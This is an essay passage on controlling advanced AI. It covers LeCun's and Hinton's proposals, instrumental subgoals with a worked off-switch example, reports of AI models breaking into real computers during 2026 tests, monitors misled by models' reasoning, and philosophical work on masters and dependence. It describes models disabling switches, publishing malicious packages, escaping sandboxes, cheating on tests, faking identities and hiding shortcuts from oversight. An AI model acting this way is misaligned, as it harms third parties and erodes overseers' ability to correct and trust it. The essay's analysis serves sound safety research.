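LeCun replied on LinkedIn two days later, presenting his answer as agreement. Crest Africa's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Says AI Needs Two Core Guardrails* quotes him as saying that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of his own idea, which he calls objective-driven AI. Engineers would hardwire a machine so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, subject to guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be "submission to humans" and "empathy", alongside many simpler ones such as not running people over. LeCun compared the guardrails to instincts and suggested that our urge to protect helpless animals of other species might be a side effect of the drive to care for our young.

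LeCun and Hinton agree that AI should care about people but disagree about whether it will submit to them. A baby controls its mother only by crying to be fed and comforted. It doesn't decide where the family lives, and its mother won't give it scissors even if it cries for them. If Hinton's plan worked, people would be safe but no longer in charge. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves "human agency". Hinton has not moved towards her view. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he again contrasted a protective mother with an obedient assistant, according to *KI als Mutter* (Magdaleno, 2026).

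LeCun wants people to stay in charge, but he doesn't expect them to be smarter than the machines. In posts that Futurism quotes, he points out that political and business leaders already direct staff who are smarter than themselves, and he predicts that AI assistants will "have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Like Vinge's slave, his machines would obey their masters yet could far surpass them. The comparison with staff is less reassuring than he suggests, because an employer can dismiss an adviser or hire another of similar ability to check the advice. People whose only advisers were far more intelligent machines would be in the position of Wiener's Roman masters.

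### How a harmless task gives a machine a reason to stay on

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. Hinton thinks a machine can behave similarly without the instinct. He told the Las Vegas conference that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

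Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both papers describe what are now called instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any goal. Other examples are acquiring resources and preventing changes to the agent's own goals.

Suppose that a library gives a machine 1,000 old letters to scan by Friday, and that the machine chooses whichever plan leads to the most scanned letters on average. There is a 10 per cent chance that the staff will switch it off halfway through. The machine could disable the switch first, which would take as long as scanning two letters. Its options are:

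- **Leave the switch alone:** 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950 letters.
- **Disable the switch:** 1,000 − 2 = 998 letters.

It disables the switch. More generally, such a machine will do so whenever

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a shutdown, L is the number of letters a shutdown would cost, and c is the number it gives up by disabling the switch. Here that is 50 against 2. The machine has no fear of death or desire for power, and only letters enter its calculation. Smith's point that a machine can't have an evil will therefore doesn't answer the argument, because the machine doesn't need one.

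### Does the argument assume a relentless maximiser?

The library's machine disables the switch because its only goal is to get as many letters as possible. A common reply is that engineers needn't build machines with goals like that. Suppose the library instead asks for a plan that yields at least 900 letters on average. Leaving the switch alone yields 950, so the machine has no reason to disable it. This makes trouble less likely but doesn't rule it out, because disabling the switch would also meet the target. If the library had asked for 980, the machine could meet the target only by disabling the switch.

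In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the argument by using decision theory to work out what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. They showed some tendency to preserve their desires and keep their options open, but he found no similar tendency towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. His result is a good reason to doubt that almost any goal leads to power-seeking, but developers don't choose goals at random. They train machines to finish long and difficult jobs, and a shutdown gets in the way of nearly all of those.

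Today's AI systems also have no single goal that anyone can identify, so we can't use the inequality above to predict what they will do. Their behaviour is better evidence. For example, AI systems broke into real computers during tests in 2026.

### A machine with a reason to defer

Another reply is that a machine's goals can include deference. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that deference can even follow from uncertainty about what people want. Suppose the library's machine now tries to do what is best for the library, but its lamp may be damaging the letters. Finishing the job is worth 50 to the library if the lamp is harmless and −100 if it isn't. The machine estimates a 70 per cent chance that the lamp is harmless.

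If it disables the switch and carries on, the expected value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. If it leaves the switch alone and the staff press it only when the lamp is doing damage, the expected value is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 = 35. The machine now has a good reason to keep the switch working, because the staff can tell whether the lamp is doing damage and the machine can't.

That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident in its own judgment. The last column below shows how often the staff can make the wrong decision before the machine does better by ignoring them.

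| Machine's confidence that the lamp is harmless | Value of carrying on regardless | Value of deferring to staff who never err | Staff error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 35 | 46% |
| 90% | 35 | 45 | 18% |
| 99% | 48.5 | 49.5 | 2% |

A more intelligent machine will often have good reason to be confident and will notice more of our mistakes. This kind of deference would therefore tend to fade as machines surpass us, which is when people would most need it.

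### LeCun's fixed guardrails

LeCun wants submission to be fixed, so that it wouldn't depend on how confident the machine is. He restated this view in February 2026, while disagreeing with Bengio, who would rather make advanced AI more like a predictive model with no goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his comment that no system can do anything useful without an objective. In his design, the system must pursue the goals people give it and must respect the guardrails "by construction". It would work roughly as follows:

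1. The machine estimates the current state of the world.
2. A "world model" predicts what would happen after each course of action it might take.
3. A cost module scores the predicted results. Progress on the task lowers the cost, and guardrails rule out forbidden results.
4. The machine takes the permitted course of action with the lowest cost.

In the library, a guardrail could reject every plan that leaves the switch broken, and the 48 extra letters would make no difference. But the machine could also talk the staff out of using the switch, or continue the work on another computer. The guardrail would have to recognise these plans too, and it can evaluate them only from the world model's predictions.

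"Submission to humans" and empathy are both much harder to define than a working switch. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of LeCun's 2022 design, quotes his suggestion that a machine could feel "good" when it perceives joy in people nearby. A machine with that drive might satisfy it just as well by making people merely look happy. The critique accepts that LeCun's design could lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody works out how to write the built-in costs.

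LeCun can fairly say that misbehaviour by today's language models is no evidence against his plan, because he considers them "intrinsically unsafe". In his view, they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training data. But his reassurance then applies only to a kind of machine that companies have yet to build at a comparable level of ability. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he also regards language models as essentially a dead end. Since then, systems based on them have proved the Unique Games Conjecture and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If LeCun is wrong about how far language models can go, the most powerful machines will be of the kind he calls unsafe. In May he still called fears of human extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

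### Would a caring machine go on caring?

In September, Hinton gave an example of how greater intelligence might make machines safer. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best method was getting rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in. Greater intelligence could therefore keep machines from taking instructions too literally, the danger that worried Domingos.

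But it is possible to understand what people want without wanting it for them, as swindlers do. Hinton said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not our well-being. He also thought a machine much smarter than us would often take control simply because that was the way to get things done.

EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that in Tenerife, Hinton asked whether a protective disposition would last in a machine that could rewrite its own code. Omohundro's reasoning gives some support for thinking it would. A machine that cares about people can foresee that it would look after them less well if it stopped caring, so it has a reason to keep that disposition. Hinton had made a similar point in Las Vegas, predicting that most AI mothers would keep the instinct "because they don't want us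 to die". But the same incentive would also preserve mistakes. A machine that, like an overprotective parent, cared about people's safety but not their freedom would have just as good a reason to resist correction.

Hinton wants safeguards besides maternal care. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he signed an open letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. His comparison is a good reason for caution if the estimate is roughly right, but it doesn't support the estimate itself.

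### What LeCun and Hinton would each have to show

LeCun would have to produce a guardrail for submission that keeps working as the machine gets better at planning. A small machine that leaves its off switch alone would prove little, since it may not have thought of a way around the rule. A more convincing test would give increasingly capable machines tasks in which evading control helps them succeed, and have independent testers look for evasions the designers had not foreseen. LeCun would also need the companies that build the most powerful systems to adopt his design.

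Hinton would have to show that the subgoals he fears arise in the kinds of machine people actually build, and that engineers can make machines whose care for people lasts. If smart machines will get around built-in submission, though, it isn't obvious why they wouldn't get around built-in care. His best answer is that a machine that really cares about people has no motive to stop caring, whereas one that submits against its other aims has a motive to stop submitting. But LeCun could reply that a machine would also have no motive to stop submitting if submission were a basic drive, with no other aims behind it.

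Both proposals therefore require engineers to give a chosen drive to a machine more intelligent than they are, and neither man has a tested method for this. If such a method existed, the choice of drive would matter most when somebody gave a harmful order. Hinton's machine would refuse it, as a mother would. In LeCun's machine, submission and empathy would conflict, so its designers would have to decide in advance which took priority.

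## AI systems that broke into real computers during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These models already existed, whereas LeCun and Hinton had argued in 2025 mostly about machines that nobody had built yet. OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving Claude in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it added a fourth in September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

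Anthropic published the fullest account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September. Its researchers reran the models from various points in the record of the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw, to test whether they would act differently. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

### The four break-ins

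All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. These exercises measure how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands, so Claude was running without the safeguards that normally stop it from hacking. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which computers it was allowed to attack.

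In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach the secret by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. Getting one seemed to require a phone number, so Claude looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but it eventually found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that check new software, installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which Claude used to enter a company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

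An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, it mistook the real internet for a complete replica and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been lucky for the organisation, because when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays.

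In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get into its practice target, but found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. In the worst run, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. The model tried to quit seven more times, but it also broke into an outsider's computer and read someone's personal information.

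### What the models did with the evidence

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that the internet it was using was simulated. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and therefore wrong, then that it was fairly confident this was a simulation. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model that had not been told about the exercise. These copies attributed 79 per cent of it to real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so about 1 per cent of the time during the incident.

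Anthropic reran the test from just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the computer it was dealing with was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

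Anthropic judged two behaviors misaligned, meaning at odds with how it wants Claude to act: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a readiness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents and no goal beyond the exercise. Tools for examining Mythos 5's internal activity showed weak signs of doubts that the model had not written down, but Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

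Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real and assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it usually answered yes, but when asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Changing the record at the point of attack gave these results:

| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
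|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all the remaining activity consisted of reading pages, without changing anything or trying to get past a login.

### A given goal and unwanted conduct

Like Domingos's route planner, Claude kept to the goal people had given it in all four incidents, but it pursued that goal by breaking into strangers' computers. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and the word does fit these cases badly, because no model rebelled. The lack of rebellion is a problem for the argument from will. Mythos 5 didn't need to want money for itself to look for cryptocurrency, which was an instrumental subgoal of the kind Omohundro described.

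A defender can reply that the instructions were poor, and the table supports this. Another Anthropic experiment supports it too. Researchers told the unreleased model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, and it then quit every time, within four turns of losing its target. Adding a sentence or two to the original instructions might have prevented that break-in.

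But somebody would have had to think of writing the sentence, and nobody had planned for a practice machine that vanished halfway through. Instructions also became less effective as the model kept working. When a reminder to attack only the named systems was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped immediately in only 40 per cent. The original run lasted for more than 1,800 actions. Software could easily repeat the reminder at every step, but it could cover only the prohibitions that people had anticipated.

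Anthropic had also made a choice that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It trained two versions of the model. The first practised on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on these it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second did not practise on those tasks, and it also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Staff found the second much more usable, the safety tests of the time showed only a small difference, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. This is a modest example of the pressure that Vinge expected to favour unrestricted machines, and it arose inside one company, without a rival government or an arms race.

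In a simulated version of the exercise, later models did severe harm less often. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. People had therefore reduced the problem within months, but not removed it. The comparison is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

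### Human error and human detection

The incidents can also be read as failures by people, who then corrected them. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, points out that people have to ensure a sealed test really is sealed. Anthropic also believes that nothing would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. Its staff found the break-ins in their own records, told the victims and published what they knew.

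No machine permanently escaped human control, either. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package, and Opus 4.6 used up its text allowance. Such limits are crude, but they work even when nobody is following the machine's reasoning. The incidents also concern machines' actions rather than growth in their capabilities, so by themselves they don't show that people would fail to stop an intelligence explosion.

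Human error explains less about other incidents that summer. OpenAI's models were also supposed to be in an isolated environment, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get secret information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI said the models went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks, Semafor reports.

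Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Moody reports that the agents in this test created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. So the lack of concealment in Anthropic's four incidents doesn't mean that Claude never deceives anyone.

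Detection was also slow. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Wiener had warned that people might act too late, and in this case it took seven months just to notice the problem. Disclosure was sometimes slow too. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and Moody writes that the company seems to have known for many months before this became public.

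### What supervisors can see

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the simulation. By September, it had corrected this explanation and regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors, another Claude model that checks records for sabotage and recklessness, was misled in the same way. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but about half when researchers deleted Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its actions. Anthropic says a newer set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, catches this behaviour reliably.

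Developers could penalise bad reasoning in training, but a result from Google shows how this can backfire. Google examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the answers became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

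Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Because training penalised these mentions, their decline doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anybody. Developers can avoid the problem by not penalising what models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why Google doesn't do so. But developers who want to keep seeing a model's faults then have to leave some of them uncorrected, at least in its reasoning, where they are easiest to see.

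Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training could be trusted. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

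The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. It is not evidence that Claude is secretly hostile, and a low risk is good news whatever the reason. Better tests might justify more confidence, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing tests may show only that training has taught the models to pass them.

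METR's reason is still a problem for the master-slave objection, because Anthropic did not choose the limits on its models' abilities as a safeguard, and much of its research is meant to overcome them. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

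## Bryson's proposal that robots should be slaves, and the master's dependence

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a title she came to regret, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that responsibility should always fall on the people who build and own a machine. Years later, after Claude broke into other organisations' computers, Anthropic told the victims and admitted its own mistakes. Bryson was writing about what people ought to build and how they ought to treat it, not predicting that machines will stay weak or obedient, so she could be right even if a singularity is on its way.

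### Servants that nobody owes anything

Bryson used "slave" to mean an owned servant, not an owned person. She thinks that servants are useful so long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can serve without being a person. She defines a robot as any artificial thing that turns perception into action in the real world, so a digital assistant that listens and talks counts as one.

Bryson's proposal came partly from her work on a humanoid robot at MIT in the 1990s. The robot had a head and a torso but no arms, and its software didn't work. Visitors still told her it would be unethical to unplug it. She recalls in Molinsky's podcast *The Robot Uprising* that when she pointed out it wasn't plugged in, they said it would be unethical to unplug it if she did plug it in.

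Bryson puts the main duty on builders, who should make robots to which their owners owe nothing. They should mass-produce a robot's body, back up its memory continuously off-site, avoid programming it to suffer, and, where possible, avoid making it look human. Then someone in a burning house would never have to hesitate between saving a robot and saving a person.

Bryson also wants to stop people from using machines as an excuse. Her example is a railway station without staff. It works well until a train skips its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. The railway company has saved on wages, but passengers can now expect only as much help as a machine can give. Bryson thinks armies would gain a similar excuse if they could blame an autonomous weapon for a killing.

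Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, explained why she had stopped using the line in talks. She had assumed everyone agrees that people can't be slaves, and had expected the title to make it obvious that robots aren't people. She came to think that "you cannot use the term 'slave' without invoking its human history". In a 2021 addition, she wrote that the metaphor may now seem insane, although electrical engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for pairs of devices. Her proposal did not change, and the abstract of her *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* ends with "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

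In the 2010 chapter, Bryson comes close to the argument from programming when she writes that people determine robots' goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. This is a good reason to hold a company responsible for a neural network that it trained, even if nobody foresaw what the network would do. But this control doesn't limit how capable a machine can become, as Samuel's draughts program showed. A superintelligent system could meet all of Bryson's conditions, with an owner, a back-up, no capacity to suffer and a company that pays for any damage.

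Molinsky's summary of Bryson's views includes the stronger claim that we needn't worry about robots trying to kill us because their programming will always reflect their builders' desires. The break-ins of 2026 show why this conclusion is hasty, since Claude was pursuing a goal that people had given it.

### Hegel's lord and bondsman

Bryson expects robots to extend their owners' abilities, much as servants once extended the abilities of professional people. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had described in 1807 how having a servant might also weaken a master. His account, in *The Phenomenology of Mind*, is famously hard to read, but its main steps are these:

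1. A self-aware being can be sure of its own independence only if another self-aware being recognises it.
2. Two such beings meet, and each tries to prove its independence. They fight to the death, because risking one's life shows that one is not tied to merely staying alive.
3. If one of them dies, the survivor gains nothing, since the dead can't recognise anybody.
4. One of them therefore gives in, out of fear of death. The winner becomes the lord and the loser becomes his bondsman.
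5. The lord makes the bondsman work on things and simply enjoys the results.
6. The lord finds that he has not got what he wanted. The recognition he receives is "one-sided and unequal", because it comes from someone he doesn't regard as independent.
7. The bondsman, meanwhile, develops. The lord's pleasures vanish as he consumes them, but the bondsman's work leaves lasting things in the world, in which he comes to recognise a mind of his own.

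The reversal Hegel describes is in what the lord and the bondsman each become. It happens while the lord is still in charge, without the bondsman rising up to take his place.

Saunders (2025), in *What’s Wrong with the Master?*, doubts that mastery defeats itself in this way, because the lord's victory is hollow only if he wanted recognition from an equal. Saunders quotes Frantz Fanon, who wrote about colonialism, on the real slave owner: "What he wants from the slave is not recognition but work." Masters who do want recognition can get it from one another. Both points apply even more clearly to machines, since people buy a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the floor, not to gain its recognition. A machine without a mind also has no obvious counterpart to the bondsman's discovery of himself, although a machine that learns on the job does become more able.

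The lord also relies on someone else's work, but Saunders points out that "depends" can mean very little. A man who kicks your bicycle whenever he passes depends on you to leave it there, yet this gives you no power over him. A master who lives off a slave's labour depends on the slave in a more serious sense. Saunders adds that even this dependence may not be complete, because the master might be able to do the work himself and merely prefer not to. Researchers can test whether the same is true of people who hand their work to machines.

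### Coeckelbergh's tragedy of the master

In *The Tragedy of the Master*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2015) used Hegel's argument to claim that the main danger of automation is that "we remain masters", rather than that we might become slaves, as people usually fear. Masters who leave the work to machines become vulnerable because they need the machines, and alienated because they no longer deal with the world directly.

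Supervising a machine doesn't restore that contact. Coeckelbergh uses "work" to mean mixing one's labour with nature, so a person who watches a screen in a control room is not working in this sense, but a person who repairs the machine is. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot is somewhere in between, since she reaches the patient only through the machine but the action is still largely hers. Coeckelbergh cites Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which described a related problem in factories. Engineers automate the routine work and leave an operator to take over in an emergency, but without the routine work the operator gets no practice for it.

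Coeckelbergh also questions the argument in *Hacking Technological Practices and the Vulnerability of the Modern Hero* (2015), a reply to Hub Zwart, who had also read our relationship with technology as a story of master and slave. Coeckelbergh found the reading attractive but worried that it makes growing dependence look inevitable, when people can change how they use their tools. He also objected that it treats people and technology as separate parties meeting for the first time, whereas human beings have always made tools and the master is "technological from the very outset".

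This second objection limits the first argument. Few of us could grow our own food, but that doesn't mean tractors control us. Losing a skill to a machine threatens people's control mainly when they need that skill to judge what the machine is doing or to manage without it. In Zwart's reading, the masters are ordinary users and the servants are the programmers who know how everything works, which suggests that dependence on machines is often dependence on other people.

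### What people lose when AI does the work

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot such growths at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the cases they would once have found.

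These were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the second period. Even with the AI, the doctors found growths in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which is below their earlier figure without it. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, so part of the fall may be due to a heavier workload or healthier patients.

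Experiments on learning allow firmer conclusions because researchers can randomly assign people to use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. These programmers failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had, and a quiz on the same day can't show what happens over a career.

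How much people learn when they use AI depends heavily on how they use it. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on Shen and Tamkin's quiz than those who had it write everything. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and largely prevented the drop in exam scores. This supports Coeckelbergh's doubt that dependence is inevitable, but somebody has to choose the version that makes students do the work.

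When people lose skills, switching off the machine they rely on does more harm. Suppose doctors find growths in 28 of every 100 patients by themselves and in 35 with AI. If the hospital turned off the AI on the first day, doctors would miss seven more cases per hundred patients. If their unaided rate later fell to 22, turning it off would mean missing thirteen more. The hospital would then have almost twice as much reason to keep the AI, even though the AI had neither improved nor resisted anyone. People who make the argument from permission usually assume the decision stays equally easy to reverse, but in this example it becomes harder.

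### Accepting dependence as the price

In *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021), Mois Navon, who works on Jewish philosophy, defends owning robot servants and accepts that owners will come to depend on them. He takes his model from Maimonides, the medieval thinker who told masters to feed their servants before themselves, never to humiliate them and to listen to their complaints. Navon wants owners to say "please" and "thank you" to humanlike robots for the sake of the owners' own character. He also wants the robots to object calmly when an owner abuses them. But he thinks calling the robot a servant helps its owner remember that it isn't a friend.

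The hardest case for Navon is the testimony of Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved in Maryland and saw slaveholding turn a kind woman cruel. Navon answers that she became cruel because the customs of the time required her to treat a human being as property and force him to obey. He argues that the owner of a machine programmed to obey has no reason to use force. Gregory Hampton, a professor of literature whom Molinsky interviewed, is less confident. He expects people who treat things as slaves to suffer some of the effects slavery had on owners, whether or not the things are conscious.

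Navon also answers two warnings from Kevin LaGrandeur, a scholar of literature and technology. The first, which goes back to Aristotle, is that slaves who become more powerful than their masters will revolt. Navon replies with the argument from will, that a mindless robot has no will to revolt. The second is that people may delegate so much to their machines that they no longer control, or even understand, what the machines do. LaGrandeur thinks this would amount to a slave revolt, and it could happen without any machine wanting it.

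Navon largely accepts this second warning. He writes that automation may well bring the dependence that Coeckelbergh describes, but "That is the price of freedom from our burdens." He rightly adds that we would be just as dependent if we called the robots companions. But calling dependence a "price" implies that owners could give up the robots if the dependence became too great, and LaGrandeur warns that they might lose the understanding they need to notice this. Accepting dependence is more reasonable for the household and care robots Navon has in mind than for systems that run a bank or a power grid. Navon also limits his argument to machines without minds.

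### Losing control without a revolt

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of worry from individual owners to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, competition will push each institution to use it, and each will then have less reason to do what people want.

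People would still have votes and money to spend, but both might give them less influence. Citizens who no longer earn wages have little to withhold, and they may rely on AI to tell them what their government is doing. Problems in one area would also spread to others. Companies enriched by automation could pay for lobbying and persuasion, and the resulting laws could speed up automation. In this account, every machine might do what its owner asked while people collectively lost the ability to change society's direction.

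States that get most of their income from oil are a partial precedent. Their governments have less need to keep citizens productive or content, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's reduced need for its people's work, at least if they are in place first.

Another possible reply is that somebody will own the machines, so power would pass from most people to a few owners, not to the machines. That would be bad for everyone else, but the owners would still be masters. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to the owners too only if competition forces them to give up decisions, because any owner who insists on understanding every choice will lose to one who doesn't. Anthropic has already taken a small step in that direction by no longer checking each of its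 agents' actions by hand. It can still reverse that decision, though, and nobody has yet shown at what point an owner would lose the power to do so.

### Would it be slavery to give machines our values?

In an essay on GBH's website, the philosopher Alva Noë considers what would follow if machines had minds instead of being mere tools. He was reacting to a radio interview in which Nick Bostrom said that people must make sure superintelligent machines have our values. Noë replies that if machines can't have values, we are only talking about making safe appliances. If they can, he argues, they have needs and interests of their own and are persons like us, and to impose our values on them is "nothing less than to advocate for slavery".

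Noë doesn't expect the problem to arise. He calls the singularity science fiction and wrote that nobody had made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. That is no longer a good description of what machines can do, but his moral point doesn't depend on it.

The dilemma is weakest where it moves from having values to being a person. A machine can steer towards some results and away from others, as Claude did during the break-ins, without having needs or feeling anything. Engineers who try to change what such a machine steers towards are doing more than making an appliance safe, but they are not obviously wronging anyone. The objection is much stronger for machines that do have interests, because LeCun's plan to build in a drive to submit would then mean creating a person to be a servant.

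Even then, giving a new mind its first values may not be the same as enslaving it. Parents shape their children's values, and a mind that doesn't exist yet has no earlier wishes for its makers to override. In *Designing People to Serve*, Steve Petersen grants that people could one day create artificial persons with full moral standing, but denies that having them do our chores must be a new form of slavery. He argues that if such a person wanted to do laundry, it would not be wrong to let her. The comparison with parents is limited, however, because good parents expect their children to question what they were taught and eventually to leave home. A designer who made sure the servant could never want anything but to serve would be doing something we would condemn in a parent.

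Bryson proposes that we never build machines with interests. This would avoid Noë's objection entirely, but only if builders can tell which designs would produce a mind that matters morally, and all of them reject those designs.

### A kind master is still a master

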